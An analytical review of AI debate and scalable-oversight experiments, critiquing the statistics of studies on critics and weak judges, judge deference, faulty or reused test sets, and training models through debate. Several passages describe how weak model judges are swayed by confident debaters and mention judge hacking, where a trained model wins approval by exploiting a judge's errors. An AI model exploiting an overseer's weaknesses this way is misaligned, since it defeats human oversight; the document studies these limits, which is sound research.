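A further difficulty is that the critic's advantage and the lift are related. The advantage is the critic's score minus the judge's score on the solution alone. The lift from the critic's opening is the judge's score after reading that opening minus the same unaided score. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own, so the two differences are almost equal, as the following figures show. The critic's advantage here is calculated from the published shares of each kind of verdict.

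| Pairing | Critic's score minus unaided judge's | Lift from critic's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 19 | 18.5 |
| Gemini | 16 | 17.7 |
| Opus | 12 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss | −6 | −1.6 |

(The researchers call the gpt-oss gap slightly negative and within noise. A gap of 6 points over 982 problems is probably neither.)

The rule therefore partly restates the result, but it also shows that judges in the successful pairings more or less adopted the critic's verdicts. The rerun with two prompts and two judges shows the same thing. With the critic's opening in view, the judge scored 84.6 or 84.7 in all four versions, just below the critic's own 85.6. Anything that improved the judge's unaided score shrank both the critic's advantage and the lift. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' hypothesis, as they say, but the same would happen with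 any judge that simply copied the critic.

The critic scored 5 points higher than the judge under the original judge prompt even when both were Qwen3.5-122B, so a difference in ability doesn't fully explain the critic's advantage. The researchers suspect that much of the effect comes from the instructions, since they had told the judge to be more aggressively sceptical than the critic.

Debate can help even when the critic is not the better classifier. A critic might score badly because half of its many objections are false, but a judge that could test each objection would still gain from the true ones. The rule describes judges that adopt the critic's overall verdict, and it may not hold for judges that do more than that.

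The rule holds up better as a practical check than as an explanation. The researchers advise developers to score both critic and judge on a small labelled sample before running debates. If the judge is likely to copy the critic, those scores will indicate fairly well how much debate would gain. The researchers describe the rule as a hypothesis supported within their own experiments and "not a law established at scale", and say they can't separate it from broader differences in capability.

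A summary later added to *When does debate help a weak judge?* mainly attributes the results to the judge's capability, stating that debate helped when the judge was above a capability threshold. This explanation fits the five pairings as well as the rule based on the critic's advantage does. An experimenter could test one against the other by giving the same judge critics of different quality, which would vary the critic's advantage without changing the judge's ability.

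### What the judges did with the criticism

The evidence for the second condition comes from transcripts. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and mark whether each judge had done its own checks, such as tracing the code on a new input. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done so for 78% to 100% of correct verdicts under every protocol. The gpt-oss judge did its own checks in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Its rate was 67% when it saw only the solution and fell to 16% when the critic's opening was added. The smaller Qwen judge did its own checks in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates, and its rate fell from 61% with only the solution to 25% with the critic's opening added.

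Two transcripts show the contrast. In one, the task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, and the proposer's code allowed totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the code. With a critic that pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived that minimum, tried a small case of its own and rejected the code. In the other transcript, a gpt-oss proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic identified that input. The judge's table of checks included a special case for zero that the program did not contain, and the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

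Each percentage for the code pairings rests on 51 to 89 verdicts, giving intervals of roughly ±10 to 13 points, so most of the drops are too large to be chance. Possible errors in the labels are a bigger source of uncertainty. A single model assigned them with no human check, and it belongs to the same family as one of the judges it reviewed. The researchers rely on contrasts between protocols because a constant bias in the reviewer would cancel out. But the bias might not be constant, because an explanation that discusses a critic's argument could look like deference even when the judge had checked the argument.

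It is also unclear how much visible checking affects verdicts. When the gpt-oss judge saw the critic's opening, its rate of checking fell by about 50 points, but its macro-F1 fell by only 1.6, which was not significant. Both of the rule's conditions fail on the same two pairings, so these data cannot show whether failing only one would block the benefit.

### Judges that gain and judges that lose

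Testing more judges produces more varied results. In the language-model part of their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used the same debaters and the same true and false statements about ten technologies as in their human experiment. Each judge again chose a statement before and after reading a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, close to the 50% a judge would score by always siding with the debater in the same position, since each debate appeared in both orders.

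For some runs, the researchers used the system prompt to give the judge a general belief about the technology, true in half of the cases and false in the other half. This brought the starting accuracy down to about 50% and changed which judges benefited:

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief | With an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 (p = 0.044) | 51.5 → 52.5 (p = 1.0) |
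| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 (p = 0.16) | 52.5 → 53.8 (p = 1.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 (p = 1.0) | 50.3 → 60.1 (p < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 (p = 1.0) | 53.8 → 60.9 (p = 0.022) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 (p = 0.068) | 52.3 → 50.8 (p = 1.0) |

The p-values include a Holm correction. Someone choosing a judge for debates would pick GPT-5.2 based on the first column of results alone, but Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the second. Part of the change may come from how the models handle instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the belief prompt asks the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments are strong enough, and different models may resolve this conflict differently. Judges without an assigned belief also had little room to improve, since most of them started above 84%.

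The study covers more than 75,000 decisions by language models, but all of them concern 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. For single judges, the researchers used tests that treat each verdict as independent, on the grounds that verdicts on the same topic had an intraclass correlation of at most 0.04. With 20 verdicts per topic, a correlation of 0.04 still gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.04, or 1.76. They report the correlation for accuracy after the debate, not for the change in accuracy, so the right correction could be different. GPT-5.2's gain would lose significance at a design effect of about 1.05, while Gemma's loss of 25 points would remain significant at 1.76.

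The study tested consultancy with only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and concluded that debate does not outperform consultancy. When not assigned a belief, that judge ended at 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. The interval for the difference is about −6 to 11 points, which includes the ten-point advantage seen in the human experiments. For the other judges, the study measured only whether debate improved on their first answers, so it can't rank the two protocols.

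Adding judges did not reliably help. Going from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven made no significant difference, which is unsurprising if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. When three copies had to discuss the debate until they agreed, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models, but lowered it by about 3 points in panels of seven copies. The difference between these two changes was significant when tested directly (8.9 points, p < 0.001). The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models.

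### Replacing debate with collaboration

If weak judges handle debates badly, one remedy is to give them less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two consultants with different answers look for the central point of their disagreement. Either consultant could adopt the other's answer. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge then gave a verdict. In the debate condition, the same models had to defend their original answers for five rounds. The test set contained 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant had started with the right answer.

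Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons across two consultant pairings, three datasets and two judges, averaging 62.1% accuracy against debate's 49.2%. The advantage differed greatly between the only two pairings tested: it was 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

The debate condition was also a weak baseline. One of the two debaters was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%, but the debate judges scored below that in seven of the 12 comparisons. In another baseline, called double consultancy, the judge read arguments from the two consultants, who did not interact. It averaged 57.0%, and with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it beat disagreement resolution by 59.3% to 56.5%. Always taking the stronger consultant's answer would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the protocols.

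That last comparison is a little unfair, since a judge may not know which consultant is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also selected a subset of questions on which each consultant was right about half the time. On this subset, disagreement resolution averaged 59% and debate 42%, so the discussions tended to move the consultants towards the truth. But these questions came from the same test set, so the result is not an independent replication.

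The judge had little influence on the disagreement resolution results, since GPT-4o-mini accepted the consultants' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The protocol therefore resembles OpenTrust, a hypothetical protocol in which the judge always believes the AI system. Jiang and colleagues state that they assume the consultants are generally honest. Under disagreement resolution, the judge saw the consultants' final positions and a note on whether they agreed, whereas in debate it read the whole transcript under a different prompt. Some of the gap between the protocols could be due to the prompts.

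Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge to see how the judge's strength affected the results, and ranked the three judges on each dataset by their accuracy without help. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the stronger ones. They conclude that collaboration suits weak judges, while stronger judges can learn from the conflict in a debate.

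This analysis uses only the pairing of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers excluded the pairing of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking because the judges on those questions did not differ significantly in ability. This is reasonable, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B had identical unaided scores on two of the three datasets. But disagreement resolution won every comparison in the excluded pairing, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a single pairing.

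The ranking of judges is fragile, because Gemma answered only two more of the 126 questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Disagreement resolution led debate by 15.9 points with Gemma and by 3.6 with GPT-4o-mini, so swapping the two judges' ranks on this dataset would move two of the three averages by about 4 points. Each average covers 367 questions, so its interval is at least ±5 points if the protocols disagree on at least a quarter of them. The deficits of 3.7 and 2.8 points are within that range. A firmer test would need several consultant pairings and judges whose unaided scores differ by more than a couple of questions.

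## Reused and faulty test sets

A confidence interval for a lift assumes that the test questions represent some larger population and that the answer key is right. Most hidden-text experiments used questions from a single reading test, and errors in the answer key of a coding test may have distorted one ranking of protocols. Calculations without a named source again use the published figures.

### One reading test, used since 2022

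QuALITY appeared in 2021. Its creators included Alicia Parrish and Samuel Bowman, who helped run the first debate experiments on it a year later. According to the judge's instructions in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, English teachers wrote the questions, and a checker with unlimited time had to reach the same answer as the writer. Five other people then had 45 seconds each to search the passage, and fewer than half found the right answer.

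| Experiment | QuALITY questions | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | 1,472 in the single-turn data | Wrong answers that had tempted hurried readers, careful readers or both |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Enough for 154 human debates and 96 consultancies | One right and one wrong answer; some questions served several sessions |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | 500 for testing, 1,586 for training | Random split; the most plausible wrong answer |
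| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 47 for people and models, 400 and 291 for models only | Science fiction; the most tempting wrong answer; one question per story among the 47 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 128 | A sample from a set of 400 |

The 2024 experiment that trained debaters through self-play also used QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues sampled from a set of 400 questions, the same size as Khan and colleagues' larger set, and adapted the earlier team's prompts, so the two experiments probably share questions.

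The results therefore share whatever is peculiar to QuALITY. Its answers rest on passages that a debater can quote and a program can check, and its creators kept questions that a quick search fails to answer. A helper who knows where to look is more useful on such questions than on most. Testing more questions from QuALITY can't show whether the lift would be as large on other reading tests. The two other hidden-text tasks that Kenton and colleagues used reduce this problem but don't remove it.

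Experiments that share a test set can still produce different results. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* compares three debate experiments that all used QuALITY. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive in the two 2024 experiments, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, but not in Radhakrishnan's at Anthropic. Radhakrishnan varied the debaters through reinforcement learning, Khan and colleagues mostly by selecting and revising speeches, and Kenton and colleagues by using different models. These different ways of making debaters stronger are a likelier explanation for the disagreement than the reading material.

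### Designs that fit the test

Researchers also adapt their designs to a familiar test. Radhakrishnan began by choosing a task that seemed suitable for oversight research, based on earlier attempts. Models in those attempts had failed to engage with their opponents, so Radhakrishnan dropped the replies and had each debater write one speech without seeing the other's. Radhakrishnan also cut the four answer choices to two. The effect of this change is unknown, but Radhakrishnan guessed that four choices would have lowered the judge's accuracy but made debate look better against some baselines. Khan and colleagues, who also used two choices, had turned to hidden stories after debate did poorly on other benchmarks.

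Choosing a setting after seeing results can make noise look like a modest lift. If debate had no effect in any of ten settings and each measured lift had a standard error of 3 points, the largest of the ten would average about 4.6 points. The lift on hidden stories was roughly 20 points, so picking the largest chance result cannot explain it. The selection still limits the claim, because the researchers looked for a setting where debate could work and then found that it worked there.

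Researchers can still do this kind of tuning with held-back test questions if they see the test results and adjust the design. Holding back questions does protect against a trained model memorising answers, which is why Radhakrishnan held back 500. But QuALITY has several questions on each story, so if Radhakrishnan split the set by question, as the description suggests, many stories supplied both training and test questions.

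### Might the models know the answers already?

QuALITY was public before companies trained most of the models in these experiments, so the models may have seen its questions and answers. Researchers usually check for this with an unaided baseline, in which the judge answers without help and without reading the story. Its accuracy on two-choice questions should be close to 50% unless it remembers the answers or can work them out from the questions and answer choices.

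Khan and colleagues' model judge scored at chance with no help, although with 47 questions the confidence interval is ±14 points. Radhakrishnan's blind judge, a version of Claude 2, scored 67% on 500 questions, clearly above chance. It may have remembered test material from its training, or it may have chosen the answers that sounded more plausible, which are often the right ones. People who had never read the stories scored 60% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which fits the second explanation. The blind judge's score alone can't show how much either explanation contributed.

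Radhakrishnan also trained the blind judge on the right answers to the training questions. Its accuracy on the test questions was 67.2% before training, 66.0% halfway through and 67.0% at the end, while the accuracy of the judge that read debates rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Any overlap in stories therefore didn't help a judge that saw only questions and answers. These results don't show what Claude 2 had learned before this training.

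Exposure could make debate look better or worse, depending on whether the debater or the judge has memorized the answers. Suppose a judge has memorized 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, so it scores 65% unaided. If debate raises its accuracy to 76% on the questions it hasn't memorized, its total is 83%, and the lift is 18 points instead of the 26 it would be with no memorized answers. But if a debater has memorized the answer key and argues less persuasively for the wrong answer as a result, debate will look better than it would with an unfamiliar story.

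The most direct check uses questions too new to be in the training data. Elasky and colleagues did this for mathematics in the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* In pilot debates, models had reached correct final answers through steps that made no sense, perhaps because they remembered the answers. The researchers then collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months and saw the same pattern, so memory was not needed to produce it. The equivalent check for hidden-text debates would use stories published after the models' training data ends.

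### How a wrong answer key can reverse a ranking

Errors in a key do little harm when they have nothing to do with the protocol. If a share *e* of the key is wrong at random and a judge's true accuracy is *a*, the measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

If a fraction *e* of the answer key is wrong, every measured lift is the true lift multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and the ranking of the protocols stays the same. With 10% of the key wrong, a true lift of 5 points appears as 4.

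A reversal requires errors that affect one protocol more than another. Take 100 programs that failed their tests, and suppose that 60 are faulty and the other 40 are valid but met a bad test:

| | Faulty programs accepted (of 60) | Valid programs accepted (of 40) | Recorded as wrongful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a good debate | 6 | 36 | 42% |
| Judge who rejects 70% of everything | 18 | 12 | 30% |

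The first judge is right nine times in ten and has the worse record.

As models improve, faulty tests account for a larger share of their measured failures. If a tenth of all tests reject valid code and a model truly solves 60% of tasks, about 13% of its failures are the tests' fault. If the model solves 95%, the share is 66%. This distorts the false positive rate, which counts only solutions the tests rejected, because that group includes all the valid code these tests mislabeled.

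### Ninety per cent of wrong code accepted

In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate on Python programming tasks and ARC-AGI grid puzzles. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. In some debates a proposer faced a critic. In others, two proposers each defended their own solution, and the judge could find both right or both wrong.

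Debate did worse than the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. On programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the code, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was right in 62% of consultancies and 11% of debates. These rates come from at most 18% of the rounds, because both solutions passed the tests in the other 82%. Even so, a gap of 50 points is much too large to be due to chance.

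Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges. The judge saw two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. For each question, they also compared the judge's verdict after consultancy or debate with its verdict on the code alone. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts and debate changed 21%. Of the changes after debate, 76% were for the worse, as measured by the tests.

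In an appendix to their May paper on five model pairings, Elasky and colleagues instead attributed the 90% to errors in BigCodeBench, the source of the programming tasks. They present this as the finding of the February analysis, although the February post blames the judges. A review had flagged 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, or 57%. It found 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests so weak that trivial code could pass, with some tasks having more than one problem.

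Task 120 shows how such an error affects a verdict. It asks for a function that returns a series of random dates between a start date and an end date. According to the instructions, both dates are inclusive and the series is as long as the number of days in the range, so 1 to 10 January should give 10 dates. The test subtracts the start date from the end date and expects 9. Both debaters wrote functions that returned 10 dates, and the judge accepted both, but the functions failed the test. The key therefore marks both acceptances as wrong, although the judge had read the instructions correctly. A judge that rejected the same code for a bad reason would have been marked correct.

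Elasky and colleagues argue that tasks with faulty tests do the most harm in adversarial formats. In consultancy, a faulty test harms right and wrong participants alike. In debate, a critic earns a reward for pointing out that the proposer's code will fail, which is true even when the test is at fault. The proposer can truthfully reply that the code does what the instructions asked, so the debate centres on the flaw in the test.

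The argument is plausible but only partly fits the result it is meant to explain. A critic who persuades the judge to reject valid code makes the verdict match the faulty test, which lowers the recorded rate of wrongful acceptance. Task 120 raises that rate for a different reason: debaters who agree on the natural reading can persuade the judge to accept that reading. In addition, the 90% figure comes from the format with two proposers, which has no designated critic.

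It is also unclear whether test errors could account for the whole increase. Suppose debate led the judge to accept every valid program and left its acceptance of faulty ones at 30%. For the judge to accept 90% of the failed programs overall, at least 86% of them would have to be valid. The share could be that high for a strong model on a badly flawed benchmark, but nobody has shown that it was.

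### Which version, and did anyone repeat the comparison?

The answer depends partly on which version of the benchmark the experimenters used. The February post says they tested on BigCodeBench+, a cleaned version, and reports the 90% under that name. Their first round of cleaning dealt with 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions, and raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points. But the May appendix says the February experiments used "BCB v0.1.2", which looks like a version of the original benchmark. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the original's software releases between June and October 2024 as running from v0.1.7 to v0.2.0.

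Both accounts could be correct if the cleaned set was built on version 0.1.2 of the original. Otherwise one is mistaken. The February post is closer to the experiment and repeatedly names the cleaned set, so its account is somewhat more likely to be correct. If it is, the count of 646 overstates the errors in the tasks the judges saw, because that count is for the uncleaned benchmark. The cleaned set could still have contained many errors, given how many more the later review found.

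The count comes mainly from language models, which read each task's instructions, tests and reference solution along with a debate transcript. The researchers compared five of the labels with a stronger model's, and all five agreed, which is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 57%. Better support comes from a sample of ten problems listed in the benchmark's public bug tracker, nine of which the review had found independently. The researchers revised 768 tasks, excluded four and left 368 unchanged. Because the review started from debate transcripts, it may have been best at finding the errors that debates expose.

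The researchers did not repeat the February comparison on the repaired set. The May results cover programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, and the June rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists BigCodeBench among the datasets they abandoned because of poor answer quality. The explanation based on test errors is therefore untested. Running the February programs through the repaired tests would be an easy first check, but only for tasks where the repair changed the tests. For task 120, the researchers changed the instructions to match the old test, so the old programs would still fail and the debaters would have to write new ones.

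The June rewrite gives a third explanation. The team stopped using debates between two proposers because debaters have no incentive to engage with each other when the judge scores them only on their own final answers. If so, the format that produced the 90% was a poor form of debate, regardless of the quality of the tests.

### The puzzles had no faulty programming tests

Errors in BigCodeBench can't explain the weak results on ARC-AGI, where a solution is right only if it matches the target grid exactly. Eight of the 16 February conditions used programming tasks, so at least three of debate's 11 losses must have been on puzzles. Six of the eight comparisons with two proposers showed a significant loss for debate, and at least two of those six must also have been on puzzles.

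Debate's only win also came from the puzzles. With a GPT-5-mini proposer and critic, debate trailed consultancy by 72.6% to 78.0%, but when the experimenters picked the best of four attempts at each speech, it led by 80.1% to 75.0%. Elasky and Nakasako see this as a sign that training might help debate. This win is one of 16 results, and its published p-value, below 0.01, may not pass the strictest Holm threshold of 0.003. The 10.5-point shift toward debate is better supported (p < 0.001), and the Qwen models showed a similar shift on puzzles. On programming tasks with one proposer, though, picking the best speeches favoured consultancy slightly but significantly for both model families.

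In May, debate helped both pairings tested on ARC-AGI-2. The team had also changed the models, the puzzles and the measure of success since February, so this does not show that the February puzzle results were wrong.

Even a correct answer key can also penalize good judgment. In one pilot mathematics debate, the proposer reached the right number by assuming the central step of the proof, so a judge who rejected that argument would have been scored as wrong. Elasky and colleagues gave this as a reason for leaving final-answer mathematics out of the May paper, but in June they added results on three sets of these problems, after correcting the labels in one set.

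### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

For the tasks that most need oversight, the answer key may be only an expert's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer key on 60% of the 92 pairs.

Each score averages four verdicts on each of 92 pairs, from two prompts and both orders of the proposals. If the pairs were independent, the interval would be about ±10 points, or 50% to 70%. Treating all 368 verdicts as independent would wrongly narrow it to ±5. But the pairs aren't independent either, because they reuse 50 proposals. The average proposal appears in 3.7 pairs, so the average pair shares a proposal with at least five others. If results for such pairs correlate at 0.1, the interval widens to about ±12.

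Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. If the pairs are unrelated, a score of exactly 60% has a p-value of about 0.055 against guessing, and Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score that high could be as much as 40%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. These improvements are some evidence of real ability, but both were measured on the same small set. A test needs about 190 unrelated pairs to have 80% power to distinguish a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

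The answer key is also uncertain. One researcher's scores determine the preferred proposal in each pair, and the test includes only pairs that this researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with the key on 77% of the 85 pairs available for comparison, with an interval of about ±9 points even if the pairs are assumed to be unrelated. Baig and colleagues think this figure slightly understates human agreement, because the two scores they compared could come from different people. But they checked their filters partly by whether the filters raised agreement in the same data, which could make the figure too high.

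If two researchers each had the same chance of picking the better proposal and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. On those assumptions, around 12 of the 92 labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only about 87%. A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches their schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals.

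The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. The lowest scored about 41%, and on 92 unrelated pairs a score has to fall below about 40% to differ significantly from guessing. Low scores could also arise if models consistently value something the researchers did not. For example, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the pairs it affected, but there were only 18 of these, so the improvement was about three pairs.

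## Experiments that train models through debate

Debate was first proposed as a way to train models, but most of the experiments described so far prompted existing models to argue. Training on a judge's verdicts can teach a model to solve problems, or it can teach judge hacking, where the model wins approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Only a few groups have trained models through debate, and they trained very few models, though they tested them on hundreds or thousands of questions. As before, calculations without a named source use the published figures.

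### Why the training run is the unit

The same training method can produce different models depending on the random seed, which determines the order of the questions and the answers the model tries. Because the model learns from its own answers, small early differences between runs can grow. For example, a phrase that fools the judge may turn up in one run and be reinforced thousands of times, but never appear in another.

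Testing a trained model on more questions gives a better estimate of that model's accuracy, but not of how accurate another model trained by the same method would be. Suppose models trained by the same method vary in accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Researchers train one model by each of two methods and measure each model's accuracy with a standard error of 0.3 points. If they account only for the error from sampling questions, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 0.4 points. Including the variation between training runs raises it to 2.2 points.

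Researchers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training. Ten checkpoints from one run show how that run developed, but they can't replace ten separate runs because they share a training history.

### Early training experiments

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each argument's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred the answer it defended to the other one. Later checkpoints won more debates than earlier ones. Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the right answers, which may explain most of the rise in judge accuracy described earlier, since the debaters' skill made little difference to the accuracy of any fixed version of the judge.

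In 2024, a preliminary report from the NYU Alignment Research Group added stricter baselines. In double consultancy, the judge reads a speech for each answer, as in debate, but the speeches come from models trained to persuade a judge who sees only one side. The researchers built 16 debaters from four models by varying how many attempts each model made at a speech. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but the trend was nearly identical in double consultancy, which lacks debate's adversarial training. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38).

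These debates had only one round, so neither side could answer the other. The 16 debaters also provided little evidence about training, since only one of the four models had been trained on the judge's preferences.

The group's final paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported a clearer advantage for debate. The researchers trained a small Llama model to win two-turn debates and another copy to win consultancies, then tested checkpoints on 433 QuALITY questions. The judge stayed fixed, and its accuracy rose by 4 points during debate training (p < 0.000001), while consultancy training had no significant effect.

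That p-value is too small to come from one right-or-wrong verdict per question. A gain of 4 points on 433 questions is a net gain of about 17 questions. Even if the judge improved on 17 questions and got worse on none, the exact McNemar p-value would be 2 × 0.5¹⁷, or about 0.00002. The test must have counted questions more than once or used the judge's stated confidence. Either way, the p-value describes the checkpoints of one debate run and can't show how much a second run would differ.

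A significant trend for debate and a nonsignificant one for consultancy also don't establish that the trends differ. The paper's appendix has a better comparison, using models trained separately for single-turn debates. With a single turn, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, and only the training differs. The two started out equally accurate. In the second half of training, every debate checkpoint had higher accuracy than every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultancy checkpoint. This conflicts with the preliminary report. Debate length can't explain the conflict, because both used a single turn, but the group had changed the base model and the training procedure in between, and each comparison included only one or two trained debaters.

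In the final paper, the fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the untrained one. The consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The researchers also replaced the trained judge with an ordinary GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across the debate checkpoints and 0.51 across the consultancy checkpoints. The consultant may therefore have learned to persuade one particular judge.

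### A critic during training

In these early experiments, the models defended assigned answers and the researchers measured the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instead let the model choose its own answer and measured whether training made those answers more accurate. In a post about the paper, they explain that after training, a developer would keep only the model's first response and discard the rest of the debate. On this view, the critic is allowed to exaggerate or even lie, as long as its criticism improves the solutions.

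The model being trained, called the policy, was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It solved problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were held back from training. The policy started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

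In the baseline, the judge reads a solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The share of favourable votes, *r*, is the reward. In debate, the same policy also plays a critic, which attacks the solution before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to estimate how well the policy could perform with a perfect judge.

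| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7 to 73.5 |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7 to 75.8 |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9 to 78.8 |

The paper gives only the lower ends of these intervals, and the upper ends here assume symmetry.

### How firm is the 45%?

The headline result is that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. With one more decimal place than in the table, the calculation is

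(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 = 0.45.

Both differences are small, so a modest error in any of the three accuracies changes the ratio a lot. The next table shows the ratio when one accuracy at a time is set to either end of its interval.

| Accuracy that changes | Gap recovered at its lower end | Gap recovered at its upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 23% | 68% |
| Judge without a critic | 54% | 32% |
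| True answers | 66% | 34% |

If all three vary at once, the interval for the share recovered is about 17% to 79%. This is still too narrow, because it covers only chance in sampling solutions, and the single run on true answers can't show how much such runs vary. Kenton and colleagues expect less variation among these runs because an answer checker gives the same reward every time, but the seed still affects which solutions the model tries.

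The paper also gives a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak. To calculate it, the researchers counted the correct solutions near each run's peak, pooled the counts for each method, and treated every solution as an independent trial. The 2.11-point lead then has a standard error of 0.70 points, so it is three standard errors from zero.

Solutions to the same problem are not independent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as independent makes the probability overconfident. A design effect of 2.4 would be enough for the 95% interval around the lead to include zero. If each problem had eight solutions, for example, a correlation of only 0.2 between solutions to the same problem would produce that design effect. Comparing the methods problem by problem would recover some precision, because a problem's difficulty affects both methods.

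### Seven runs

Counting solutions also ignores differences between runs, and the appendix reports only three baseline runs and four debate runs. The baseline runs differed only in their seeds. Three of the debate runs limited the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words respectively, and the fourth used another critic prompt. Because each debate setting had only one run, nobody can separate the effect of a setting from that of a seed.

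Kenton and colleagues justify pooling the debate runs by noting that they behaved similarly and varied about as much as the baseline seeds. This suggests that the result does not depend on one word limit. But sets of three and four runs give very poor estimates of variation. Even if the two sets had the same observed spread, the true standard deviation among debate runs could be anywhere from a sixth to four times the baseline's.

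With four debate runs and three baseline runs, an exact two-sided rank-sum test can't produce a p-value below 2/35, or 0.057. The test ranks the seven runs by accuracy. There are 35 ways to choose which three ranks belong to the baseline, all equally likely if the method made no difference. The two most extreme are the one where every debate run scores above every baseline run and the one where every debate run scores below. A fourth baseline seed would have lowered the minimum to 2/70, or 0.029.

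A t-test can reach lower p-values because it uses the sizes of the differences, but it assumes that runs are roughly normally distributed. It would find the 2.1-point lead significant if the standard deviation of the measured peaks between runs were below about 1.1 points. The published intervals imply roughly 3,200 solutions per baseline run and 1,600 per debate run, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the runs' true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the lead would no longer be significant. Publishing the accuracy of each of the seven runs would settle whether it is.

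### Choosing the peak and scoring it on the same data

For each run, Kenton and colleagues chose the stage of training with the best validation accuracy, allowing for sampling error, and reported the accuracy from those same validation results. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Pooling solutions does not correct this, because the researchers chose each run's peak before pooling.

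This bias may not cancel out when the two methods are compared. The baseline's accuracy rises and then falls, so only a few stages have accuracy near its peak. Debate's accuracy levels off, so many stages have similar true accuracy, and each debate measurement is noisier because it includes fewer solutions. Both differences inflate debate's measured peak more than the baseline's.

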